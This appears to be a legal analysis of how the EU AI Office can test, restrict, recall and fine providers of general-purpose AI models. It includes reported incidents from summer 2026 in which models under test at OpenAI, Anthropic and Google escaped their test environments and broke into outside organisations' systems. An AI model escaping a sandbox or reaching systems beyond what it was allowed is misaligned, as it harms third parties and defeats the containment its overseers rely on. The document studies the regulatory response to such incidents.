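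The safety research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), which is developing the biological tests, names SaferAI and GovAI among the consortium's other members. The consultancy Technopolis Group won a contract covering sociotechnical risks.

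These contractors give the AI Office expertise that would be hard to build quickly in its evaluation unit. The unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But a contract to design tests doesn't make an organisation an independent expert under Article 92. If the Commission appointed SaferAI to test a model, for example, the provider might question SaferAI's objectivity because it has publicly called for firm enforcement. That objection would probably fail, because the checks in the regulation concentrate on ties to providers.

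The AI Office is also trying to improve the testing that providers arrange under Article 55. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July workshop with 19 organisations where the office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Reliable outside reports could reduce the number of models the office has to test itself.

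In January 2027 the European Commission will hold another workshop, on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, covers how long such access should last, whether it should include training data and internal logs, and how to settle disputes over its scope. The Commission would face much the same questions when writing its first access decision under Article 92.

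## Models that have not been released

The AI Office's power to test a model is less certain before the provider releases it. On 3 August 2026, the day after enforcement began, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission could "demand to evaluate models before regional release". It also said American developers faced "pre-release review" by two governments.

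The Commission has not announced a power to test models before release, and its press release of 31 July does not mention such testing. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the Commission's AI Act help site, lists "requesting access to a model for evaluations" but doesn't specify when the Commission can do this. It also mentions that providers of the most advanced models have to notify the Commission during development, so the news report may have combined this requirement with the power to request access.

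The Next Web also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which the EU had sought access to for months before the company agreed in June to share it. Anthropic agreed voluntarily, before the Commission had the power to require access.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model but doesn't specify whether the model must already be on the market. It doesn't create an approval procedure, so a provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model. Recital 114 in the Act's preamble calls for providers, not the Commission, to evaluate the most advanced models before their first release. Whether the Commission can demand access to a model before release depends on whether the Act applies to unreleased models.

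### The testing incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations.

| Company | Public disclosure | Outside organisations | What the company told the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face, with effects on customers in the EU | Reported the incident to the AI Office and volunteered documents |
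| Anthropic | 31 July 2026 | Three organisations | Informed the Commission before the public and volunteered documents |
| Google | 18 September 2026 | Three companies | Not publicly known |

Herbosch recounts that during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got out of the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, more than a month later. According to Huxiu, Hugging Face did not publicly try to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it to repair the damage. Huxiu also reports that safety experts found an earlier warning sign: OpenAI's staff had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let the training continue.

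Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosure came days after OpenAI's. Google followed in September and, according to Soares, said that its Gemini model had treated the three companies' systems as part of a cybersecurity test.

The AI Office followed up with formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report that both companies' incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. The companies could therefore argue that the Act did not apply.

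### Arguments that the Act applies before release

At least one duty clearly begins before release. The two-week deadline for notification under Article 52 can start as soon as a provider knows that its model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk. A company that plans in January to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run must therefore send its notification within two weeks, even if it won't finish the model until May or release it until September. If the Act did not apply to unreleased models, this part of Article 52 would have no effect.

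The Commission believes that the safety duties also begin before a model is released. It told Soares that the provider of an advanced model must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". PPC Land reported that the July 2025 guidelines also define a model's lifecycle as beginning with that run. Freshfields traces this position to Recitals 114 and 115, which call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.

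The binding text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The duty to protect a model from theft would also make little sense if it began only on release, because a provider whose poor security let a thief take the finished weights a day earlier would not have breached the Act.

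Signatories of the Code of Practice have gone further by promising to proceed with a model's development only if its systemic risks are acceptable, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made this promise. But it is voluntary, and a code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes.

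Article 2(8) excludes research and testing from the Act before a model is on the market but, under its last sentence, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. If a model under test enters a real company's computers, the Commission could also argue that the test is now taking place in the real world, whatever the developer intended.

The Act's definition of real-world testing weakens this argument. It covers the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. That describes a planned trial, such as trying out a diagnostic tool in a hospital, and fits poorly with a model that escapes from a test by accident. The Commission would have a better case against a developer that knowingly let its model interact with other people's live systems.

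### Arguments that it does not

The main obstacle for the Commission is the rest of Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models that are not yet on the market or in service. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He added that the law was not written with agents escaping during testing in mind.

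Article 3(63) has a similar effect, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company can therefore argue that its testing is outside the Act and that the model it is testing is not yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense. It can also argue that it is not a provider, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market and it has not done so.

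Zhang Ying, writing in Huxiu, argues that these definitions create a structural gap. The duties to document, evaluate and secure a model and to report incidents are all written for models that have reached the market. In Zhang's view, the legislators had a finished, static model in mind, while the dangerous models of 2026 were still in internal testing and their developers did not intend to release them.

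The gap reflects the Act's design as a product law. Article 1, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy, *CHAPTER I*, refers to "harmonised rules for the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models". EU product law usually covers goods placed on the market, so a toy maker must meet safety rules for the toys it sells, but those rules don't govern every prototype in its workshop. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

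Gori also compared the problem with the EU's rules on liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want an incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

California's Senate Bill 53 strengthens the case against the Commission. Pistillo notes that it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The EU's legislators did not include a similar requirement in the Act. The Act's first recital mentions the "development" of AI among the things the law covers, but a company would reply that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

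Neither reading easily fits the whole text. If Article 2(8)'s exclusion for research and testing covered everything before release, early notification would be pointless. If all the duties applied from the first day of training, the exclusion would mean very little for the most advanced models.

A compromise reading would apply the lifecycle duties to a model's development only once the model reaches the market. The AI Office could then ask how the provider had assessed risks and protected the weights during training, and could fine it for doing either badly. Early notification would remain an exception that lets the office prepare, which is the purpose Recital 112 gives for it. This is probably the most natural reading for a model that is later released, but it gives the Commission no power over a model that causes harm in testing and is never released.

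### A new model in training

Suppose the company that sent its notification in January finishes training in May and plans to release the model in September. In the Commission's view, the company must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of training. The AI Office could ask in March how the company protects the model's weights, and could seek access in June to test the nearly finished model.

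On the narrow reading, the company only has to give the Commission the notification until September. It could refuse access in June because the model is still being developed and tested. If it then cancelled the release, the AI Office would never be able to test the model.

The company has the better textual argument about access, because a model in training is the clearest example of what Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude. A court would probably uphold the duty to notify, because Article 52 expressly covers a condition that has not yet been met. This does not mean that every other duty and power applies at the same time.

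In practice, refusing access would gain this company only three months. When the company released the model, the AI Office could use all its powers at once and would already have reason to look closely. A company that expects years of supervision may prefer to share a model early, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The AI Office might also learn about the new model by asking about the company's security practices for the models it already sells.

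### A model used only by the company's staff

Companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Pistillo also cites METR's finding that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Staff can use such models to write code, review security or develop the next generation of AI, so misuse or loss of control could do serious damage even if a model has not been released.

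Recital 97 says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its 2024 questions and answers, the European Commission adds the condition that the model must not have systemic risk. The recital supports this condition by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

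A small model that sorts a company's internal mail would probably meet all the conditions. If the company also used the model to reject job applicants, it would affect people's rights and the exemption would no longer apply. A frontier model used only to help engineers tidy up code would not be exempt either, because it has systemic risk regardless of the task.

The duties may still not apply to a model that loses the exemption. Recital 97 also says that they begin once a model is on the market, and a model that only employees can use is not obviously on any market. Article 2(1) makes it harder for the Commission to argue that the duties apply, because it covers providers that place AI systems on the market *or put them into service*, but for models it mentions only placing on the market.

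Pistillo offers a way around the problem that relies on the software surrounding the model:

1. The company builds its model into an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to internal tools.
2. It supplies the system to employees in the EU. This can count as putting the system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supply "for own use in the Union".
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider puts into service a system containing its own model, the model should count as being on the market.
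4. The duties for general-purpose AI models then apply.

The argument matters in practice because a company needs to connect a model to other software before staff can do much with it. Pistillo also warns that if the argument fails, the Act could, oddly, cover an internal system built on a narrow, weaker model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include internal business use. If any business use inside a company counted, placing something on the market would differ little from putting it into service. The Commission's guidelines do, however, list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market.

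The third step is the weakest because it rests on a recital. EU courts have repeatedly held that a recital cannot depart from the articles of a law, as Pistillo notes when discussing a different part of the preamble. The second step depends on where people work. The Commission could use this argument if a company let its staff in Dublin use the system, but the company could avoid it by limiting access to staff in California. Another clause covers AI systems outside the EU whose output is used within it. That might include a system whose research results are sent to Dublin, but this clause too refers to systems and not to models.

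A company could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems built and used solely for "scientific research and development". The Act does not define the term. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which sets lighter requirements for small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions than for research aimed at developing products.

By that comparison, a small model that researchers train to study deceptive behaviour would be exempt. A general coding model that speeds up work on the next commercial release would not be, because its purpose is partly to improve a product. The comparison is imperfect because basic research on a new way of training can end up in a product, and some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, are far larger than a laboratory. Even so, the words "sole purpose" make Article 2(6) a poor defence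 for a general-purpose model that staff use for everyday work.

### An unreleased version of a model already on sale

The Commission's case is strongest when the unreleased model is a new version of one that people in the EU can already use. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that whatever the original provider develops from the same large pre-training run is "never a new model".

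Suppose a provider released a model in the EU in March 2026 and in October is testing an experimental version, trained from the same base, that is much better at hacking. On the Commission's view, this is still the March model. Because that model is already on the market, the provider can no longer rely on Article 2(8) or Article 3(63), which concern the time before a model is on the market. The AI Office could ask about the October version, test it and require the provider to reduce its risks.

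The provider could answer that the guidelines do not bind the courts and that no customer has ever had access to the October version. It might also argue that a model with very different abilities is a different product, even if it shares a base with an older one. That last argument is reasonable in ordinary language, but it would be awkward for a provider that has used the same rule to claim the August 2027 deadline for new versions of an older model.

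The later deadline could also help the provider. If the base model was on the EU market before August 2025, the Commission's view would make the unreleased version part of that older model. The AI Office would then be unable to enforce the duties until August 2027, even after establishing that the Act covers the version.

The public does not know which of these situations best describes the models in the summer incidents. If OpenAI's test models came from a pre-training run that had already produced a released model, the Commission has a fairly good case. If they came from a new run, the company can rely on the exclusions for research and testing. The companies know which it was, and finding out is one of the most useful things the Commission can do with its requests for information.

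### How the Commission has explained its position

In September, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares. The spokesperson was answering a question about Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led negotiations on the Act, also told Soares that the Commission has the legal powers it needs. But when he listed them, he referred to restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open whether the Commission can act on models that have not been released.

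The Commission sounded more cautious in October. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

This approach would leave ordinary research alone and let the AI Office act when research harms other people, but it is hard to find support for it in the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and an agent that breaks into someone's computers has not been supplied to them. Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. The clause on output used in the EU also offers little support, since the victim of a break-in is not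 using the agent's output.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it argued that a company had failed to assess and contain risks while developing a model it later sold. Its recent steps are consistent with either argument. Uuk reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents had affected the EU. It would need this information to show an effect on the EU market. In December, Bloomberg's sources described a possible case based on poor risk assessment during internal research, which fits the lifecycle duties better.

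Even a court victory might come too late to affect the model in question. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can simply say it has shut down a model and is using another. He thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent further incidents. Virkkunen told the Financial Times, in remarks summarised by Uuk, that such incidents are likely to recur.

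The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by explaining how it interprets the exclusions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which outlines the Commission's planned guidance, records that stakeholders have asked for this on both Article 2(6) and Article 2(8). They singled out pre-clinical research and product development, not frontier models escaping from tests. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published guidance on either exclusion.

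## Orders to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Once a model is on the EU market, the Commission can require its provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk or stop supplying the model. Article 93(1), in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, allows it to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- under point (a), "appropriate measures to comply" with Articles 53 and 54;
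- under point (b), mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- under point (c), measures to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Future of Life Institute points out that Article 93 doesn't expressly oblige a provider to comply, whereas Articles 91 and 92 do. It bases the obligation on the general duty to cooperate in Article 53(3). This makes little practical difference, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a measure.

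Article 93 doesn't specify what a request must contain, and the Commission doesn't have to consult the AI Board first, although the AI Office must do so before an evaluation. But according to Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, providers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation wherever the AI Act has no more specific ones. The Commission would therefore have to state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter was urgent, give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it.

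### Which breaches each measure covers

Point (a) covers the baseline duties of every provider, including the duties to cooperate and to appoint an authorised representative. If a provider has not published a training summary, the Commission can require one without first testing the model, whether or not the model has systemic risk.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To order a specific safeguard, the Commission has to use point (b), which requires an evaluation of the model first. If a provider released a model without testing whether it could help hackers, it would breach Article 55, but the Commission couldn't use point (a) to order the missing tests. If the Commission's own evaluation then raised no serious concern, it couldn't order anything under point (b) either.

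The gap is most awkward for incident reports. Filing an overdue report is not a mitigation measure, so neither point clearly lets the Commission order a provider to do it. The Commission could argue that filing is part of the duty to cooperate in Article 53, and so falls within point (a). But that argument would bring nearly every duty under point (a) and leave its reference to Articles 53 and 54 with little purpose. In practice, the Commission can obtain the same facts through a request for information.

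The Commission does not have to use point (b) for every breach of Article 55, because it can also fine a provider without ordering it to change anything. Recital 164 lists measures as one of several ways to enforce the obligations. The Commission has difficulty prescribing a particular safeguard before anyone has tested the model. This limit makes some sense, since officials would otherwise be making engineering decisions for a company based on documents alone.

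Point (c) is harder to interpret because it states no condition of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission take a model off the market without an evaluation, although the Commission would need an evaluation to require a much milder safeguard. A provider could argue that the legislators can't have intended this, and that point (c) applies only where point (a) or (b) would also justify action. The Commission could reply that it may need to act before an evaluation is finished, or after a provider has refused the access needed for an evaluation.

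On either reading, the words "necessary and appropriate" would require the Commission to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. Withdrawing a model over a late training summary would be hard to defend unless the provider had already ignored a request to publish it. The AI Office itself describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as options for serious cases, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

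### Binding commitments

Under Article 93(2), the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. Cornelißen describes this optional dialogue as the usual step before an order.

During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. Under Article 93(3), the Commission may then, by decision, make the commitments binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". For example, a company whose agents had escaped from a test might promise to run future tests on machines with no internet connection and to have an outside firm check them.

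Commitments are the fastest way for the Commission to secure a binding safeguard, because Article 93(3) does not require a prior evaluation. By offering them, the provider avoids an order it had no part in writing. Lawfare compares the procedure to the one in EU competition law, where a company can offer to change its behaviour and end an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the law.

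The procedure covers only systemic risks, so the Commission can't use it to bind a provider to a better copyright policy. Even for systemic risks, the provider has to offer the commitments first. Article 93(3) doesn't require the Commission to consult anyone about them, whereas in competition cases it must publish a summary and invite comments from rivals and customers. Outside experts might therefore see a weak commitment only after the Commission had accepted it, if the Commission published it at all.

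Article 6(2) of the procedural regulation lets the European Commission reopen a closed fining case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the earlier decision relied on false or incomplete information, if the systemic risks change significantly, or if measures prove ineffective. The clause on ineffective measures refers to measures requested under Article 93(3), but that paragraph concerns commitments. The drafters probably meant Article 93(1).

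The Commission's power to fine a provider for the broken commitment itself is less certain. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, whereas the provider offers a commitment. The Commission could argue that its decision turned the offer into a measure. But the AI Act, unlike competition law and the Digital Services Act, does not expressly allow fines for breaking binding commitments.

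In 2013 the Commission used the express power to fine Microsoft €561 million for failing to show some Windows users the choice of web browsers it had promised. The Commission did not have to prove the original competition case. Under the AI Act, it may have to reopen a case and prove the underlying breach, which would make commitments less of a burden for providers and less useful to the Commission.

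Before enforcement began, Lawfare argued that the first structured dialogues would show how willing the AI Office was to confront providers, since vague, non-binding assurances would suggest that it wanted to avoid conflict. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any binding commitments.

### Interim measures

An evaluation or a dialogue could take months. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's procedural regulation therefore lets it order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market. It must show:

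- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- a prima facie infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act.

The Commission can issue such an order without a completed evaluation or proof that would support a fine. If a newly released model were giving users working instructions for making a nerve agent, and the provider had no record of testing for this, the Commission could suspend the model before investigating.

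The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens a fining case. In his comments on the draft, Uuk called this limit arbitrary because investigations of complex models take time and a serious risk may appear halfway through. The final text kept the limit, and it doesn't specify how long an interim measure can last or whether the measure ends when the case opens. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission orders interim measures during a case and for a fixed, renewable period.

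If the investigations the Commission is reportedly preparing into OpenAI and Anthropic are fining cases, it would have to order any interim measure against either company before opening them. Once they are open, it would have to rely on Article 93.

Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that it could use interim measures against models already on sale. This power isn't express in the final text, but it largely follows from the Act's definitions, in Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*. "Making available" covers any supply of a model in the course of business, not only the first, so an order that prevents a provider from making a model available can stop further supply of one that people already use.

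### Whether the Commission could give itself this power

Neither Article 93 nor any other article of the AI Act on general-purpose AI models mentions interim measures. The power to order them comes from an implementing regulation that the Commission adopted itself. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, argued in April that the regulation's Article 5(3) exceeded the Act and should be removed. It said that the Act and the market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't go further than the law it implements.

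As a fallback, CCIA Europe asked for a right to be heard and a requirement for evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final version of Article 5(3) includes neither. Providers may still have a right to be heard through Article 94, but the market surveillance regulation lets an authority act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases, and every interim measure is by definition urgent.

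The legal basis of the procedural regulation supports the industry's case. The Commission cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining cases. A ban on a model is neither an evaluation nor a fine. Article 1, which describes the regulation's scope, doesn't mention interim measures, and the preamble doesn't explain them. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it.

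Uuk supported the power, arguing that it follows from the precautionary principle in EU law and that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who rely on it. These arguments explain why the Commission would want the power, but not where the Act grants it.

The Commission has a better argument based on a competition case, *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective. The Commission could likewise argue that its power to withdraw a model implies a power to suspend the model during an investigation.

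The comparison is imperfect. Since *Camera Care*, EU legislators have written interim measures into the general competition regulation and the Digital Services Act, so a court might infer that they deliberately left such measures out of the AI Act's rules for models. The Commission also has less need for interim measures here, because Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict a model without an evaluation. On balance, CCIA Europe appears to have the stronger case, though no court has ruled on the question.

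A further weakness is that Article 101 does not list failure to comply with an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. If a provider ignored one, the Commission would probably have to fine it for the suspected infringement itself. For both reasons, the Commission would be safer requesting an urgent restriction under Article 93(1)(c) and citing Article 5(3) only as a second legal basis, if at all. The Commission had not announced any interim measure by early December.

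### What withdrawal and recall would mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers (the people and organisations using it) already have. Both definitions cover measures that aim at these results, even if they fail.

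The natural approach is to apply the same meanings to models. The distinction then depends on whether anyone outside the company holds a copy.

| How users get the model | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the provider's API | Block some customers, functions or versions in the EU | Refuse all requests from the EU | Much the same as withdrawal, because customers hold no copy |
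| As a copy on a customer's own servers | Stop sales to new customers | Stop all deliveries | Have customers stop using their copies and delete them |
| By downloading published weights | Limit downloads to approved users | Take down the provider's download page | No reliable way to reach existing copies |

#### A model served over an API

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for a whole region. China Daily (2026) reported that Anthropic did so in June 2026, after the US Department of Commerce ordered it to on national security grounds. According to Euronews (2026), the company had to block all users outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that such measures should not be discriminatory.

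An EU withdrawal would work the other way round, with the provider blocking only users in the EU. Some could get around the block by disguising their location, but most businesses would probably not build products on access that could fail at any moment. The Commission could also easily check compliance by trying to use the model from Brussels.

#### A model inside thousands of products

The technical step may be just as simple when thousands of companies have built products on the model, but the consequences are much greater. Products that rely on the provider's API would all lose the model at once. A hospital's transcription tool and a bank's customer service assistant could stop working on the same day, even though neither organisation had broken any rule. CCIA Europe raised this concern about interim measures, and it applies equally to withdrawal.

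Cornelißen advises developers to write software that lets them change models by altering a setting. He also suggests that project managers treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and rehearse a move to a second provider. A company that changes models may also have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and, in a regulated field, update its safety documentation, which is harder than changing the setting.

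The Commission could reduce the damage by ordering a restriction first. It might bar the provider from taking new customers, have it disable only the dangerous function, or set a deadline for existing customers to move. Proportionality would probably require the Commission to consider these options unless the danger was immediate.

Some customers run a licensed copy of a model on their own servers. The provider can demand that they delete it only if the licence allows this. Article 93 covers only providers of models, so the Commission can't use it to order customers to stop using their copies. An authority with powers over the customers' AI systems would have to act instead.

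#### A model anyone can download

Recall is least useful for a model with published weights. BSA, the software industry association, notes that such a model may still be running in thousands of places across the EU after its original provider has stopped hosting it. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures against open-source models could be technically unworkable.

The provider can remove the weights from its own page and ask other websites to take down their copies, but it often can't cancel the permission it has already given people to use the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open models use, is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. Even if the licence allowed cancellation, the provider usually wouldn't know who had downloaded the model.

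Withdrawal would still make the model harder for casual users to find and discourage large companies from adopting it, but it would do little to stop someone who had already saved a copy and wanted to use it for an attack. The Act defines recall by what a measure aims to achieve, so if a court applied that definition to models, a provider that had made a genuine effort would probably have complied even if copies survived.

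For a dangerous open model, the Commission's powers are therefore most valuable before release, when their legal basis is weakest.

### The statement of 11 September 2026

On 11 September 2026, the Commission publicly linked its power to recall models to particular incidents for the first time. According to El Financiero's *La Comisión Europea exige a los proveedores de IA mayor control*, which carried an AFP report, a journalist had asked Regnier about claims that OpenAI's agents had attacked about ten more websites. His reply included the call for providers to get their house in order.

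According to Cornelißen's fuller account of the briefing, Regnier said that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks. He added that "in extreme cases and where necessary" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

Regnier listed the powers in Article 93 and said the strongest were for extreme cases. He did not say that the Commission was considering a recall or name a model that might face one, so his statement was milder than the threat described in Cornelißen's headline. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, though no longer unthinkable.

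The threat is also poorly suited to the incidents, because the models involved were reportedly not yet on the EU market, and a provider can't withdraw a model it isn't supplying. The Commission could restrict a related model that people in the EU use, but it would have to show that this model has the same problem.

By early December, the Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93. Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rules out a formal measure against either company up to that point. The Commission also has not publicly evaluated any model, so it does not appear to have the evidence it would need to order mitigation.

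### Switching to another model

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that providers can avoid much of its effect by saying they have fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so a model may already be obsolete by the time the Commission finishes investigating it.

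The Commission counts later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so a provider could not escape an order just by renaming its model. But a model from a new run is legally new, and the Commission would need a new evaluation before it could order mitigation, even if the provider had repeated the mistake.

Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, puts more weight on deterrence. He told Soares that the EU needs clearer rules to discourage corporate irresponsibility, backed by enforcement and dissuasive fines. Fines suit breaches that have already happened, because a company can't avoid them by retiring the model. But a large company might accept an occasional fine as a cost of moving quickly.

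Pandit suggests directing measures at the way companies work. He thinks regulators should clarify what mitigation they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its provider has solved the safety problems. Such a restriction would have addressed the summer's incidents more directly than a recall, because the agents needed an internet connection to reach their victims.

The Commission could most easily apply such a rule to future models through binding commitments. Article 93(3) refers to commitments that address a systemic risk, not a particular model, so a company could promise to isolate every model it tests. The promise would still bind the company after it replaced the model that caused the problem. But the Commission cannot impose a commitment, and a company that expects to replace its model within months has little reason to offer one unless it fears a fine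 or a restriction on its next release.

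## Fines and the procedure that leads to one

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models and sets out when it can do so. The Commission can fine a provider even if the model concerned is no longer in use.

### The four grounds

Under Article 101, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently":

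- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The last three grounds cover obstruction, so the Commission can impose a fine on any of them without proving that the provider broke a rule about the model itself.

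The Act does not list the "relevant provisions" that a provider can be fined for infringing. They clearly include the duties in Articles 53 and 55 on documentation, copyright and safety. The Future of Life Institute considers it "highly plausible" that they also include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk and appointing an authorised representative. This reading is convincing, because the Commission could otherwise do little about a provider that failed to notify it.

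This ground also covers an overdue incident report, which the Commission has no clear power to order under Article 93. The Code of Practice is not part of the Act, so if a signatory breaks a commitment in the Code, the Commission still has to show that the same conduct breached the Act.

A fine does not require the provider to change anything. The Commission must use Article 93 to order a change. If the breach continues after a fine, the Commission could presumably fine the provider again for the later period.

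### Intent and negligence

The Act doesn't define intent or negligence, but the EU courts have interpreted the same words in other laws. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company acts intentionally or negligently if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive. Not knowing that the conduct was illegal is no excuse, even if the company's lawyers gave it bad advice. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the Court added that an authority does not have to show that a company's management knew about the breach.

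A provider might fail to report a break-in by one of its agents because its lawyers read "serious incident" narrowly. If the courts follow *Schenker*, the lawyers' opinion would not protect it. The provider would do better to argue that the law was too unclear for even a careful company to know what it required. That argument is strongest for models still in testing, since a Commission official told Euronews in October that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing.

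Poor organisation can also count as negligence. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who will handle a formal request and to build in legal review and accuracy checks. A provider with such checks could cite them to argue that a wrong answer was an honest mistake, unless a competent reviewer would have caught it.

### The ceiling

One ceiling applies to all four grounds: 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover T of €500 million:

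0.03 × T = €15 million, so T = €500 million

Below that turnover the ceiling is always €15 million, and above it the ceiling rises with the size of the company.

Under Article 101, a provider that gives the AI Office false information about a general-purpose AI model can be fined up to 3% of its turnover. Some commentary, including Lawfare's article of May 2026, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for procedural breaches such as false answers. That limit comes from Article 99 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*) and covers false information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk products. The Digital Omnibus extended it to false information about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model, but did not change the 3% maximum for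 false information about the model itself.

The table below applies Article 101 to a small firm and two large providers, and compares the results with those under two other EU laws. For 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion and Meta about $201 billion. The table converts these figures to euros at that year's average exchange rate, about $1.13 to the euro.

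| Company | Annual turnover | AI Act, Article 101 | GDPR | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm (invented) | €20 million | €15 million | €20 million | €1.2 million |
| Meta | €178 billion | €5.3 billion | €7.1 billion | €10.7 billion |
| Alphabet | €356 billion | €10.7 billion | €14.3 billion | €21.4 billion |

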